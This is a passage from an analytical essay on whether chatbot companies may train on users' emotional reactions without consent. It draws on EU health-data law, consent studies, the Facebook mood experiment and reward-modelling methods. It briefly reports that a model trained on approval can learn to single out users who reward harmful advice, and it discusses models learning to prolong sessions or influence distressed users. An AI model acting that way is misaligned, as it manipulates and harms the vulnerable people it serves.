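Patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can reverse the decision later. The opt-out does not affect permits that an authority has already granted, and it covers only data that can still be identified as the patient's. A member state may let public bodies, or others carrying out public health tasks, use the data of people who have opted out. Whoever uses the data must need it for a public purpose, such as health surveillance or important research, and have no other timely and effective way to obtain it. National law must add safeguards.

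Most of the regulation applies from 26 March 2027, but the rules on secondary use mainly start on 26 March 2029. Genetic data, clinical trial data and some other categories follow on 26 March 2031. It is therefore too early to know how many people will opt out or how strictly the authorities will examine applications.

Some critics doubt that an opt-out is enough. *Ethical and social reflections on the proposed European Health Data Space* argued before the law's adoption that patients probably would not expect their records to be used to train AI. People interviewed for *The European Health Data Space* welcomed the control that the opt-out gives patients, though one feared that mass opt-outs would make research samples useless. In focus groups for *Perspectives on Health Data Sharing Among Patients*, patients with mental illness set stricter and more detailed conditions for accepting an opt-out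 than patients with physical illness.

The regulation also covers data from wellness apps, which it defines as software that the manufacturer intends people to use for processing electronic health data, specifically to provide health information or to deliver care outside formal health care. An app sold as a mental health companion could fit this definition. A general chatbot probably does not, even though people discuss their health with it, because the definition depends on the manufacturer's intent.

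Wellness-app status mainly requires a company to share data with approved outsiders, rather than restricting the company's own training. Very small companies are exempt, and member states may add stricter safeguards for these data. The permit system covers outsiders who request access through a public authority, so a company that trains on chats it already holds needs no permit, though the GDPR still applies. The regulation also doesn't restrict private data-sharing contracts, so an arrangement like the one with Loris could proceed without a permit if it complied with other laws.

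### How many patients agree, and who is missing

Health research partly tests developers' claim that too few people would consent, or that those who did would be unrepresentative. The best evidence is de Man and colleagues' review of 15 studies of routine health records. In the 13 studies that used only opt-in consent, 84% of people agreed, while in the one study that used only opt-out, 96.8% did not refuse.

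The averages hide enormous variation, since consent in the opt-in studies ranged from 18.6% to 99%. A single American vaccination survey, which asked parents at the end of a telephone interview, supplied almost half of the people in the opt-in average. How researchers asked seems to matter a great deal:

| Method of asking for opt-in consent | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| By post | 56.5% |
| In conversation | 85.5% |
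| During registration or intake | 90.3% |

People gave broad consent more often (90.1%) than consent for a specific study (79.2%). But researchers mostly sought specific consent by post and broad consent in person or at registration, so how they asked may explain much of the gap.

Only one study compared opt-in and opt-out consent directly. Researchers in South Australia randomly assigned 1,129 mothers to receive an opt-in or an opt-out letter about linking their children's vaccination and hospital records. In the opt-in group, 21.3% agreed, while 4.4% of the opt-out group refused, so the researchers could use the records of the other 95.6%. The default apparently determined whether about three-quarters of the mothers had their children's records included.

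Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands replaced its opt-out system after an internal check found that about nine in ten patients did not know about secondary use. From January 2020, it asked new patients for consent through an online portal or at reception. *From opt-out to opt-in consent for secondary use of medical data* (Lutomski and Manders, 2024) reports that, of 101,437 patients, 65.3% had agreed by June 2023, 7.9% had refused and 26.8% had not responded. If the hospital had counted silence as agreement, it could have used 92.1% of the records.

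Early in the study, the hospital tried to telephone 700 patients who had not responded. Of the 363 who gave an answer, 316 (87%) agreed. Many had missed the question or thought they had already answered it. Silence was therefore a poor sign of opposition. It had been an equally poor sign of agreement under the earlier opt-out, because most patients did not know they had a choice.

People who agree may differ from those who do not, which is called consent bias. At Radboud, 74% of patients born in the Netherlands agreed, compared with 48% of those born in Turkey and 45% of those born in Morocco. Agreement was 72% among people in their sixties but 54% among those aged 80 or over. Refusals were most common in the fertility department, at 17%.

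Even a high consent rate can hide a serious bias. In a New Zealand breast cancer register covered by de Man and colleagues' review, about 90% of patients with invasive cancer consented. Some 3% of them had metastatic disease, meaning that the cancer had spread, compared with 13% of the patients without recorded consent. The share among all patients was therefore about

$$0.9 \times 3\% + 0.1 \times 13\% = 4\%.$$

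A researcher who used only consenting patients' records would underestimate it by a quarter. The missing patients may not all have refused, since some may never have received a consent form.

In the opt-in studies that found differences, people who consented tended to be healthier and to have more education and higher incomes. The two opt-out studies found fewer differences, but two studies are too few to show that opt-out removes the bias. The evidence on mental health is mixed. In a Dutch study of people taking an epilepsy medicine, patients who also took antidepressants were about twice as likely not to consent. But Tazare and colleagues cite survey research in which people who had experienced poor mental health were more willing to share data.

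These figures weaken the claim that asking for consent always leaves too little data. Chatbot users might not agree to training at the same 84% rate, however, because most of the patients were asked about medical research, often by a hospital that was treating them. A chatbot company could measure the rate by asking a random sample of its users and publish the result. It would also have to check whether the users who refused differ from those who agreed, since a reward model trained only on the second group's reactions could be biased.

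### How far the comparison with chatbots holds

A doctor has a professional duty of confidentiality and can lose her licence for breaking it. A chatbot company must follow data protection law and keep its promises, but it doesn't belong to a comparable profession, so users may expect less secrecy than patients do. The lesson about expectations still applies to the panic-attack chat, because the woman is describing the same symptoms she would describe to a doctor, and for the same reason, but it has little relevance to a complaint about a chart.

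The case for using health records without individual consent depends heavily on public benefit. Research on records can improve treatment for everyone, and the European Health Data Space requires applicants to explain the benefit before they receive any data. Chatbot training can also have wide benefits, such as better responses to people who mention suicide, but it may serve only to increase use of the product. Developers can rely on the argument for medical research only if they show that their particular project has a comparable benefit.

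Independent oversight is the health sector's most useful lesson for chatbot companies. Most of these companies decide for themselves whether training is necessary and whether their filters are good enough. An outside body could make these decisions for sensitive chats. If a company released a new model every few hours, the body could not spend three months reviewing each update, so it could approve a training programme in advance, with limits on the data and purposes, and inspect the results from time to time.

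Commercial control makes the comparison less favourable to developers. The Royal Free could have refused to give its records to DeepMind, and a health data access body can turn down a company's application. A chatbot company both holds the chats and profits from training on them, so no separate organisation can refuse it access. This avoids one source of surprise, because the woman's chat need not leave the company she wrote to. It also means that the company's promise to be careful is worth less unless somebody outside can check it.

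Chatbot users can get a better model within weeks, whereas patients may wait years for research on their records to improve care, if it ever does. But the chatbot company does not normally tell its users what it learned. The European Health Data Space requires anyone who uses its data to publish anonymous results, and a chatbot company could do the same by reporting which complaints it trained on and whether the replies improved.

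The regulation also provides a way to tell individual patients about significant health findings. Whoever uses the data informs the access body, which informs the hospital or other data holder. That rule suits a hospital whose patient has an untreated illness, but it would be a bad model for chatbots. A company would have to keep training data linked to users' accounts and might send a user an unwanted judgement about her mental health, with no doctor to explain it.

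## Whether training on emotional reactions is fair to users

### What a click on "accept" authorises

Consent can make an otherwise wrongful act permissible. For example, an invitation makes someone a dinner guest rather than a trespasser. The philosopher Heidi Hurd calls this "moral magic", a phrase Solove (2024) applies to privacy in *Murky Consent*.

Consent to one use of personal information does not automatically cover another. What the woman with panic attacks agreed to by clicking "accept" depends on what she could have understood by it. She surely knew that the company would process her messages to answer them, but she may not have expected it to train on her anger. Privacy policies do little to correct this. King and colleagues found that developers use ambiguous words such as "may" to describe training on chats.

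Solove thinks most consent in privacy law is fictitious. In the United States, people often count as consenting because they kept using a service, although doing nothing doesn't show that they agree. Under European law, people consent by clicking, but those tired of consent requests click just to make them go away. Even experts can't fully predict what algorithms will do with the data. A recorded click may even make matters worse by giving a company the confidence to use data more aggressively.

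He proposes that the law treat such consent as "murky", which would give a company only weak, limited permission. The company would have to ask in a way that matches the risk, respect people's reasonable expectations, put their interests before its own and avoid unreasonable risks. In one of his examples, a company adds AI training to its privacy notice. If people would not reasonably expect the training, the notice would not authorise it, even if they clicked to agree.

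Better wording in consent notices helps only up to a point. In *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (Communications of the ACM), Barocas and Nissenbaum describe a "transparency paradox": a simple notice leaves out the details that matter, while a complete one would confuse even sophisticated readers. In medical research, they note, an ethics board decides whether a study is worth its risks before anyone asks a patient to sign, while online the user's click is usually the only safeguard.

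Solove's worry about consent fatigue applies better to cookie banners than to a single question about a single conversation. Developers can also ask people who use a chatbot for their mental health for consent. *DIAL* (2025) used conversations from a mental health chatbot whose users had opted in to research when they signed up, though they agreed before they knew what they would write.

### Four arguments against training without consent

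**The norms under which she wrote.** Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that information should move in ways that fit the setting in which people shared it. Nissenbaum, in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes such a movement by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the "transmission principle", which is the condition under which it passes on. A patient's symptoms may go to her doctor in confidence, but the same symptoms should not go to her employer. In a passage from her book *Privacy in Context*, reproduced by Internet2, she describes privacy as a right to have our expectations about these movements mostly met. Applied to the chat, the argument runs:

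1. People reveal information under norms about who will receive it and on what condition.
2. The woman described her panic attacks to a chatbot in order to get help.
3. Training puts her words in front of new recipients, such as reviewers, and uses them for something other than helping her.
4. Breaking the norms under which someone confided wrongs her, unless the new use serves the values of that setting well enough to justify it.
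5. Training on her reaction without her agreement therefore wrongs her, unless the company can give such a justification.

A developer can reply that chatbots are too new to have settled norms, and a survey offers some support. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports how 300 American ChatGPT users each judged 30 short scenarios in which someone shared their conversations with an organisation. The scenarios varied by recipient, purpose, topic and safeguards. The survey found no significant difference between judgments of hospitals and insurers, or of research and advertising, though contextual integrity would suggest that people judge these differently.

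Only consent, anonymisation and the removal of identifying details made a significant difference, and it was small. On a 100-point scale, people rated the sharing about 4 points less appropriate if nobody had informed them than if someone had asked them first. Ratings were almost the same whether people were asked or only told.

But the average rating was only 37.6, so people may have disliked every version too much to distinguish between them. The scenarios also involved sharing chats with an organisation, which may seem worse than a company using the chats itself. The survey weakens the claim that users have precise norms about what their chats are used for, but gives developers little reason to think users are content.

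Privacy norms are easier to see when people learn that somebody will read what they wrote. Meyer (2018), in *The Cambridge Handbook of Consumer Privacy*, describes how the note-taking service Evernote announced in 2016 that selected employees could read users' notes to check its machine learning, unless users opted out. After protests, Evernote quickly changed the plan to opt-in consent. A chatbot user's account of her panic attacks is at least as private as most notes.

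**Taking advantage of a vulnerable moment.** This objection concerns how the company obtains the data:

1. It is wrong to take advantage of someone's distress to obtain something she might refuse to give when calm.
2. A person having a panic attack is in no state to consider what may happen to her words later.
3. The company gains useful training data from what she writes in that state.
4. If it keeps and uses the data without giving her a real chance to refuse, it takes advantage of her distress.

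*The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that more than a million people a week have ChatGPT conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also cites research on "intangible vulnerability", people's tendency to underestimate the long-term harm of giving companies access to their emotional lives, compared with tangible risks such as fraud. Other research it cites found that people reveal more to a chatbot that discloses things about itself. A company that designs its chatbot to seem like a confidant therefore bears some responsibility for what people confide.

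The company can answer that it did not cause her panic and that it helped her, perhaps for free. A locksmith who comes out at night also earns money from someone's emergency, and people don't object if the price is fair. This is a good answer to the charge that profiting from distress is always wrong. It is weaker when the customer doesn't know the price, and a user who has never considered training doesn't know that the company gets to train on her message in return for its help.

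Companies cannot solve the fairness problem with a long consent form in the middle of a crisis. Kwesi and colleagues found that people saw an extra login check as protection but became less willing to use a chatbot that had one, because it added effort at a vulnerable moment. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) therefore recommends privacy by default, with longer storage only for users who opt in. Most of the exploitation argument would disappear if a company left distressed conversations out of training until it had asked users about them through dynamic consent.

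**Helping to build something that influences others.** A user might accept the risk to her own privacy and still object to what the model learns from her:

1. Emotional reactions teach a model which replies comfort, persuade or hold people in a particular state.
2. A company can use that knowledge to influence similar people against their interests.
3. It is wrong to use someone's feelings for this purpose without her agreement.
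4. A company should therefore not train on her reactions without consent if it might use the model in this way.

Experiments with simulated users have shown that a model trained on approval can learn to single out the few who reward harmful advice. Retailers can make the same kind of inference. Barocas and Nissenbaum describe how Target studied the purchases of the few customers who used its baby shower registry, then looked for the same patterns among all its customers to find women who were probably pregnant. They call this the "tyranny of the minority", because what a few people disclose can reveal information about others who never agreed to share it.

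The Target example also shows a weakness in the argument. If 10,000 anxious users freely agreed to training, the model could learn to influence anxious people just as well, and the woman's refusal would protect nobody. Her refusal could still matter to her, since people may reasonably decline to take part in something they think is wrong, even if it will happen anyway. But the people the model later influences need limits on its use, no matter who supplied the data.

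Developers can add that a good reply also has to influence people. A chatbot that persuades someone to breathe slowly or call a friend has learned what works on frightened people. The objection is therefore strong against training a model to sell things or encourage compulsive use, but weak against training it to calm people, provided that the company tests what the model has learned and doesn't reuse it elsewhere.

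**What people stop saying.** The last objection is about consequences:

1. People who know that a company scores their distress will hide or soften it.
2. A chatbot gives worse help when people hide what is wrong.
3. Training on distress therefore harms some of the people it is supposed to help.

There is some evidence for the first premise. *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025) found posts in which people worried that developers might read about their health. Some kept their descriptions vague, and one sometimes pretended to be a therapist asking about a client. Ploug's *In Defence of informed consent for health record research* (2020) cites studies reporting that between 12% and 15% of patients withhold information because of privacy concerns. Such caution would also distort the training data. For example, a reward model trained on the supposed therapist's chats would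 treat a frightened person's reaction as a professional's.

On the other side, 47% of the people in Tran and colleagues' survey had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT and 27% had used it for mental health support, although they doubted that their chats would stay private. Participants with mental health disorders in *A Conditional Companion* (2026) hardly mentioned privacy. Both studies recruited people who already used chatbots, so they missed anyone too worried to start.

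It is also unclear whether training is people's main worry. Kwesi and colleagues asked 354 Americans who regularly used chatbots for emotional or social support how various privacy controls would change their willingness to do so. Being able to delete conversations or an account raised their willingness more than being able to opt out of training, which participants found hard to understand. Training may therefore do little to discourage these conversations at present, partly because people do not know about it. That should not reassure companies much, because this ignorance also weakens users' consent. A company could learn more by explaining the training clearly to a random half of new users and comparing how often each half returns to discuss personal problems.

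### Three arguments for using the reactions

**A duty to help at little cost.** The argument comes from Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. Anyone who can save the child by getting muddy ought to do so. *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society* extends this to health records through a collective version, in which each person gives a little and the total does great good. Its example is a population that could end a blood shortage if everyone posted a few millilitres. For chats, the argument would be:

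1. If each of many people can contribute at small cost to a large benefit for others, each ought to do so.
2. Reactions from many users can make a chatbot much safer for people in distress.
3. With names removed and good security, each user bears only a small risk.
4. Users therefore ought to let the company train on their reactions, and it need not ask them first.

To defend its version of the third premise, the paper on health records estimates that breaches at American healthcare providers exposed about 0.02% of people's records a year, while about 0.7% of people suffered a road traffic injury in 2009. Hospitals also keep the records whether or not anybody studies them, so refusing consent does not remove the risk. This point is weaker for chats, because a company that trains on them may keep them much longer than it otherwise would.

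Ploug objects that the duty to rescue is a duty to prevent harm, whereas this argument relies on a duty to provide benefits. Someone must wade in to save a drowning child but has no duty to buy an inflatable toy for a child who is happily bathing, however cheap it is. He accepts that people should help others but thinks they may choose how. The woman could give blood or volunteer for a study instead of donating her chats. He also thinks the harms include stigma and lost trust as well as breaches.

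Müller (2022), in *Is there a civic duty to support medical AI development*, adds that sharing data has never rescued anyone in an emergency. A person shares a record long before the accident, and someone else later carries out the rescue, perhaps with a tool the data helped build. The comparison with the pond therefore fails, but the blood example largely holds, since donors also give before they know who will need it.

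Two other problems are more serious for a chatbot company. First, the health paper accepts that research on mental health may carry more than minimal risk, and that researchers should then seek consent where practicable. A chatbot company can usually ask for consent. Second, her duty to give something does not by itself entitle somebody else to take it. A charity may not take a rich man's savings, even if he has a duty to give. Governments can collect taxes without each person's consent, but they answer to voters and courts in a way that a private developer does not.

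**Fairness among users.** Someone who refuses to contribute still gets the better chatbot:

1. Everyone who uses a chatbot benefits when earlier users' reactions have made it safer.
2. People who accept the benefits of a shared effort should carry a fair share of its costs.
3. Letting the company use one's reactions is part of that cost.
4. Someone who benefits but refuses to contribute is therefore free-riding.

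This argument is fairly persuasive for the programmer whose code failed three times, because he benefits directly from other programmers' complaints and risks little by adding his own "ugh, wrong again". Participating on the same terms would burden the user in the panic-attack chat more, because she would be giving up an account of her illness.

The effort is also less shared than the second premise assumes. Users did not agree on the rules, and the company owns the result and can charge for it. Subscribers may feel that they already contribute through their monthly fees.

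Fairness can also favour collecting more data from some groups. Müller discusses the concern that medical AI may work poorly for people who rarely appear in its training data, such as those with certain skin tones. Similarly, if all anxious people opted out, a chatbot might learn mostly from calm ones. But asking the people technology already serves worst to give up more privacy hardly seems fair. A company could instead invite them to contribute data, pay them and let them help decide what the model should learn.

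**The cost of not learning.** Developers' best argument is about the next person in distress:

1. Chatbots sometimes fail people in distress.
2. A company will miss some of these failures unless it examines how such people react.
3. A company that could find a serious failure but chooses not to look shares the blame when it happens again.
4. A company should therefore learn from distressed users' reactions.

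Meyer makes a related point in a chapter title about companies that "fail to study" their customers. People tend to notice the risks of studying users and overlook the risks of leaving a product untested. If a chatbot keeps giving a stock answer to people who have already seen two doctors, a strict rule against examining their complaints protects their privacy but makes it harder to improve the answer for the next person.

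The conclusion is sound, but the company can learn from a reaction without training on it. It could investigate complaints, correct its instructions to the chatbot and test the change with clinicians. It could also train on conversations from people who opted in. The case for using other people's chats would be strong only if these methods missed serious failures, and even then mainly for messages that show what went wrong.

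The arguments lead to much the same conclusion as the legal tests. Notice and an easy way to refuse are enough for the programmer's complaint, but the company should ask before it trains on the panic-attack chat. None of the arguments for use justifies training on her message without asking, and asking her after the chat would answer much of the case against use.

### The Facebook emotional contagion experiment

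In January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feeds of 689,003 people for a week to find out whether emotions spread through written posts (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014). One group saw fewer posts with positive words and another saw fewer with negative words. Each such post had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being omitted from the feed, depending on the user, but remained visible on the page of the friend who wrote it.

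Each group had its own control group because positive posts were about twice as common as negative ones. A user who lost 10% of the positive posts in her feed lost 4.68% of the whole feed, so Facebook removed 4.68% of posts at random from the feeds of comparable control users.

People who saw fewer positive posts used a smaller share of positive words in their own posts, by 0.1 percentage points, and a slightly larger share of negative ones. People who saw fewer negative posts changed in the opposite direction. The effect size (Cohen's $d$) was at most 0.02, a tenth of what researchers conventionally call small. The average participant posted about 200 words that week, so the largest effect was roughly one fewer positive word for every five people.

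The consent dispute concerned the researchers' claim that users had agreed to Facebook's Data Use Policy, "constituting informed consent for this research". Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, had decided its ethics board did not need to review the project because Facebook had conducted the experiment for internal purposes. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* identifies the two main complaints as the lack of any further consent and of meaningful outside review.

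In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor, Verma, defended the decision to publish on the grounds that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the American rules for research on people. But he was concerned that the company's methods might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

Defenders pointed to the tiny effect. The psychologist Tal Yarkoni thought talk of manipulation was overblown, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research. Meyer and Chabris, in *Please, Corporations, Experiment on Us*, attributed the outrage to "a kind of moral illusion". Later research by Meyer and colleagues gives this some support. Many people who read about a leader testing two policies on different groups complained that nobody had asked for consent, but fewer than 1% raised the issue when the leader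 imposed one of the policies on everyone without testing it, according to Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*.

People do seem to apply an inconsistent standard. Facebook was already choosing which posts to show, and nobody knew whether its usual choice was better for users' moods. By the same reasoning, a chatbot company that compares two versions of a reply may treat its users no worse than one that releases either version untested. But this reasoning applies to experiments, and the woman objects to the use of her words. She could accept the company testing new replies on her and still not want it to train on what she said about her illness.

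The small effect is relevant to harm, but it is not evidence that anyone consented. A nurse who reads a neighbour's medical file out of curiosity wrongs him even if he never suffers for it. The average effect can also be small even if a few people are affected more strongly, and the published averages do not show how users with depression reacted.

Facebook also argued that no researcher had seen any text, because software counted the words. A chatbot company could argue the same if only software labelled its users' reactions. That would address the fear of a stranger reading the chat but not the argument about influence, because the model learns from the words whether or not a person reads them. A trained model can also keep applying what it learned for years, whereas Facebook's experiment ended after a week.

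Adam Kramer, who designed the experiment, later wrote that its benefits "may not have justified all of this anxiety", as quoted in *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood Manipulation Experiment*. Esade's *Why do people hate corporate experiments?* describes research which found that users sometimes don't mind hidden experiments and sometimes become furious, and that their reactions are highly predictable. A company could therefore describe its training plan to a sample of users before it starts, and ask all users for consent if the response is strongly negative.

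### Four variations on the panic-attack chat

If the company uses the label only to reduce harmful replies, the influence argument is much weaker and the harm of not learning matters more. The use is also closer to the user's reason for writing, so the breach of norms is less serious. The exploitation argument remains, because a good purpose doesn't give her a chance to refuse. This limit is also difficult to apply in practice, because "see a doctor" is usually not a harmful reply. A company that kept to it would have to discard her complaint unless somebody established that the advice had failed her.

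**The company uses the label to lengthen sessions.** Longer use sometimes means people enjoy a product, as Meyer notes about Facebook. But she distinguishes what people want at the moment from what they want to want, as when someone trying to stay healthy takes a second helping of dessert. At two in the morning, the woman may want to keep talking and also wish she would go to sleep. A model that learns to keep her talking serves the first wish at the expense of the second.

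The duty to help and the fairness argument both fail here, because neither she nor other users receive a benefit that would justify the burden. The influence argument applies fully. Even her consent might not be enough, because under Solove's duty of loyalty a company may not put its own interest in longer sessions ahead of her interests.

If the user is a fifteen-year-old girl, the exploitation argument becomes stronger because she has less experience of judging what a company might do with her words. The duty to help becomes weaker, since people generally expect smaller sacrifices from children than from adults. Asking a parent for permission to use this particular chat could strengthen the chilling effect, because the request might reveal that she had been having panic attacks. A girl who knew this might not write at all. A general permission at sign-up would avoid the disclosure, but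 the parent could not know what she would later confide.

Excluding teenagers' chats still has a drawback, because a model trained only on adults may misunderstand teenagers. The fairest solution is probably to keep her chat out of ordinary training and study teenagers' needs in separate research, with an ethics board and volunteers who are not in crisis.

**She would have agreed if asked.** Solove suggests asking what people would consent to if they could consent meaningfully, and a use that most would refuse clearly fails that test. If she would gladly have agreed, training on her chat does not go against her wishes, and the arguments from exploitation and broken norms are much weaker. But the company has still made a decision that was hers to make. Doctors may rely on what an unconscious patient would have wanted because they cannot ask her, but the chatbot company can ask this user the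 next time she logs in.

The company also does not know which users would have said yes. Most of the silent patients who answered the Dutch hospital by telephone agreed. If 87 of 100 silent chatbot users would also agree, the company would still override the wishes of the other 13, and it could not identify them without asking.

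## Which training signals remain under stricter consent rules

A chatbot company that had to ask before training on users' reactions would lose more or less training signal depending on what the rule covered. The table compares three regimes for a consumer chatbot in the EU. Under today's opt-out, the company relies on legitimate interests and trains on chats unless the user refuses, although health data already needs explicit consent or another exception. A middle regime would require opt-in consent only for training on emotional reactions, and the strictest would require it for all training on chats. EU law currently imposes neither.

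An asterisk marks legal analysis on a point that no court or regulator has decided for chatbots.

| Signal | Today's opt-out | Opt-in for emotional reactions only | Opt-in for all chat training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Usable unless the user opts out, and some companies use them even then* | Rating usable, but emotional parts of the attached chat need opt-in | Opt-in, which a well-explained button could supply* |
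| Corrections and rephrasings | Usable unless the user opts out* | No change | Opt-in |
| Emotional text | Usable unless the user opts out*, with explicit consent if it reveals health | Opt-in | Opt-in |
| Voice or camera cues | Depends on the company, with emotion recognition largely banned at work and school | Opt-in, and the ban remains | Opt-in, and the ban remains |
| Crisis flags | Helpline banner allowed*, training on flagged chats doubtful* | Banner allowed*, training needs opt-in | Banner allowed*, training needs opt-in |
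| Paid raters | Free to judge invented chats, while real chats follow the user's setting* | Real emotional chats need opt-in | All real chats need opt-in |
| Consenting user panels | Usable within the consent given | No change | No change |
| Simulated users | Usable | Usable unless built from emotional chats without opt-in* | Usable unless built from any chats without opt-in* |
| Aggregate statistics | Usable if anonymous | No change* | No change, unless they steer training* |

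### What each rule would change

The middle regime still allows training on corrections, which are probably the most useful reactions a developer has. "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" identifies the fault and reveals nothing about the user's feelings. Under the strictest regime, the company could not train on even this message unless the user had opted in, although few people would mind sharing it.

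A thumbs-down is explicit feedback, so the middle regime would still let the company use it, but the company could no longer also use the angry or frightened conversation that came with it. Under the strictest regime, clicking a well-explained button could itself count as consent to use the rated reply.

For voice and camera cues, the main change is that both stricter regimes would require users to opt in before a company could train on a transcript of their angry speech. Google may now use such transcripts unless the user turns a setting off. Chang and colleagues recorded the mouse movements and gaze of workers who had agreed beforehand, so a similar study could go ahead under current rules or either stricter regime.

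Stricter rules could do the most harm to crisis detection. The woman with panic attacks would still see a helpline banner, because showing one is not training. But the company could no longer use flagged chats to improve its detector unless the users agreed, and people in the most distress may be the least likely to answer a consent question. A legislator could allow this one use without consent if an independent body approved it first, as under the European Health Data Space.

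Paid raters could still judge invented conversations. To read real ones, as OpenAI's contractors do, they would need users to opt in, for emotional chats under the middle regime and for all chats under the strictest. Simulated users need a similar condition on their training data. Otherwise, a company could train a simulator on the chats of people who had refused, then train the chatbot on the simulator's reactions.

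Aggregate statistics could also become a loophole. A company might train fifty versions of its chatbot without using any user's reactions, release each to a small group, and keep the version that drew the fewest complaints. It would still be selecting for users' approval, though more slowly than with a reward model. A strict rule would have to cover such repeated selection while still allowing companies to count complaints to find faults.

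Unlike the other two regimes, the middle one depends on software to read every message and identify which ones express a feeling, which is a practical weakness. *WildFeedback* (2024) tested a GPT model on the related task of spotting dissatisfaction in WildChat conversations, and the model found 48.4% of the dissatisfied messages. People were not very consistent either, with agreement of 0.54 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If a filter for emotional reactions did no better than the model, about half of those reactions would still end up in the training data.

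Emotion is also a poor guide to what needs protecting. A calm description of a diagnosis needs more protection than "Ugh, wrong again," which is emotional but almost harmless. A rule that required opt-in for sensitive conversations, whatever their tone, would follow the GDPR's categories more closely. It would still need a filter to identify those conversations, but health is easier to define than frustration.

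### Who goes missing when people have to agree

Developers fear that users who opt in would not be representative of all users. Suppose a chatbot gives the same blunt reply to 1,000 users, of whom 200 are distressed. The reply displeases 60% of the distressed users (120 people) and 20% of the other 800 (160 people), so the true rate of dislike is 28%.

The company now asks for consent, and 10% of the distressed users agree, compared with 40% of the rest. It has data from 20 distressed users, 12 of whom disliked the reply, and from 320 others, 64 of whom disliked it. Overall, 76 of these 340 users, or about 22.4%, disliked the reply. The data makes the reply look better than it is because most of the distressed users, who were more likely to dislike it, are missing.

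Statisticians have a standard repair, which is to weight each person by the inverse of their group's consent rate. Each distressed user who agreed counts as $1/0.1 = 10$ people and each of the others as $1/0.4 = 2.5$. The estimate becomes

$$\frac{12 \times 10 + 64 \times 2.5}{20 \times 10 + 320 \times 2.5} = \frac{280}{1000} = 28\%.$$

This works only if the distressed users who agreed resemble those who refused. Suppose instead that the distressed users who disliked the reply also trust the company less, so only 5% of them agree, while 17.5% of the other distressed users do. The company gets 6 people from the first group and 14 from the second. That is still 20 out of 200, so it sees the same 10% consent rate and applies the same weights:

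$$\frac{6 \times 10 + 64 \times 2.5}{1000} = 22\%.$$

The weighted estimate is now as wrong as the unweighted one was before, and the company could not detect the error from the consenting users' data alone. It would have to contact some of the people who refused and ask only what they thought of the reply.

Even the successful repair requires the consent rate among distressed users, which the company may have no right to find out. To calculate the 10% rate, it must know that 200 of its users were distressed, including the 180 who refused. Running a distress detector over the chats of those who refused would use their health data for the project they declined. An anonymous survey would be more respectful, although people who refuse training may also ignore surveys. The weights also make the result fragile, since one distressed user who changes her mind about the reply moves the estimate by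 a percentage point.

Unlike in the example, distressed users are sometimes more willing than others to share their data. For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), researchers surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and offered them $20 for their chat logs. 237 (21%) accepted. People with lower well-being and people who confided more in chatbots were more likely to accept. If the consent rates in the example were reversed, with 40% of the distressed users and 10% of the rest agreeing, the data would show 64 dislikes among 160 people, and this 40% rate would be an overestimate.

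The payment and the software may each explain part of this, since the software let people review and redact their logs before sending them. Donors also chose which conversations to share, so the sample of chats could be biased as well as the sample of people.

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) found that 425 established ChatGPT users who agreed to a follow-up data donation chatted about as often as 342 who did not, with medians of 0.252 and 0.259 conversations a day. But everyone in the comparison had already shared a ChatGPT history, and how often people chat is a poor guide to how they feel about a reply. Like patients' consent to research, chatbot users' willingness to share data seems to depend heavily on who asks and how. A company can't assume it knows the direction or size of the bias in data from users who consent.

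### Whether ImplicitRM could correct for refusals

A newer statistical method deals with a similar gap, the silence of users who like a reply but never copy it. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* proposes the method, called ImplicitRM, which splits each observed action into two hidden causes:

$$Y = Y^* \times T.$$

$Y$ is 1 if the user copied the reply, $Y^*$ is 1 if she liked it, and $T$ is 1 if she was inclined to act on her opinion. If she didn't copy the reply, there are three possibilities: she liked it but didn't bother to copy it, she disliked it and would have copied a better one, or she disliked it and never copies anything.

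ImplicitRM estimates the probability of each. Suppose that, for a certain kind of reply, it puts the chance that a user likes it at 0.6 and the chance that she is disposed to act at 0.3. The chance of no copy is $1 - 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.82$. The chance that she liked the reply although she did not copy it is then

$$\frac{0.6 \times (1 - 0.3)}{0.82} \approx 0.51.$$

The method therefore trains the reward model to treat this uncopied reply as 51% liked and 49% disliked, whereas a cruder program would record it as disliked. It then updates both estimates and repeats the calculation.

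In tests, ImplicitRM's scores matched people's true preferences much better than those of a reward model that counted silence as dislike. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of conversations rated for safety, ImplicitRM explained 79% of the variation in preferences, compared with 55% for the cruder model and 75% for the best rival method. On HelpSteer, a set rated for helpfulness, it explained 31%, compared with 12% and 28%. The advantage was largest when few satisfied users reacted. However, the tests simulated feedback by hiding some of the ratings in explicitly rated datasets, so they did not involve real users who kept quiet for reasons of their own.

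The method assumes that, for the same request and reply, users who liked the reply are as likely to act as users who didn't. This may be roughly true of copying, but it fails for consent in the second version of the example, where distressed users who disliked the reply were also less willing to share their data. The tests could not reveal this problem because each reply in the datasets had a single correct label. In real chats, two people can judge the same reply differently, and one of them may be less willing to share their data.

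A more basic obstacle is that ImplicitRM needs the text of every conversation, including those without feedback. When someone refuses consent, the company loses the request and the reply as well as the reaction, so it has nothing to assign a probability to.

Even where the company has the text, the data may not show how many users like a reply. A copy rate of 18% is equally consistent with 60% of users liking the reply and 30% being disposed to act on it, or with 30% liking it and 60% being disposed to act on it. The proof that ImplicitRM is unbiased assumes that it has estimated these probabilities correctly. ImplicitRM could help a company learn from users who opted in but didn't react, but it can't replace data from users who did not opt in.

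### Chats from people who agreed

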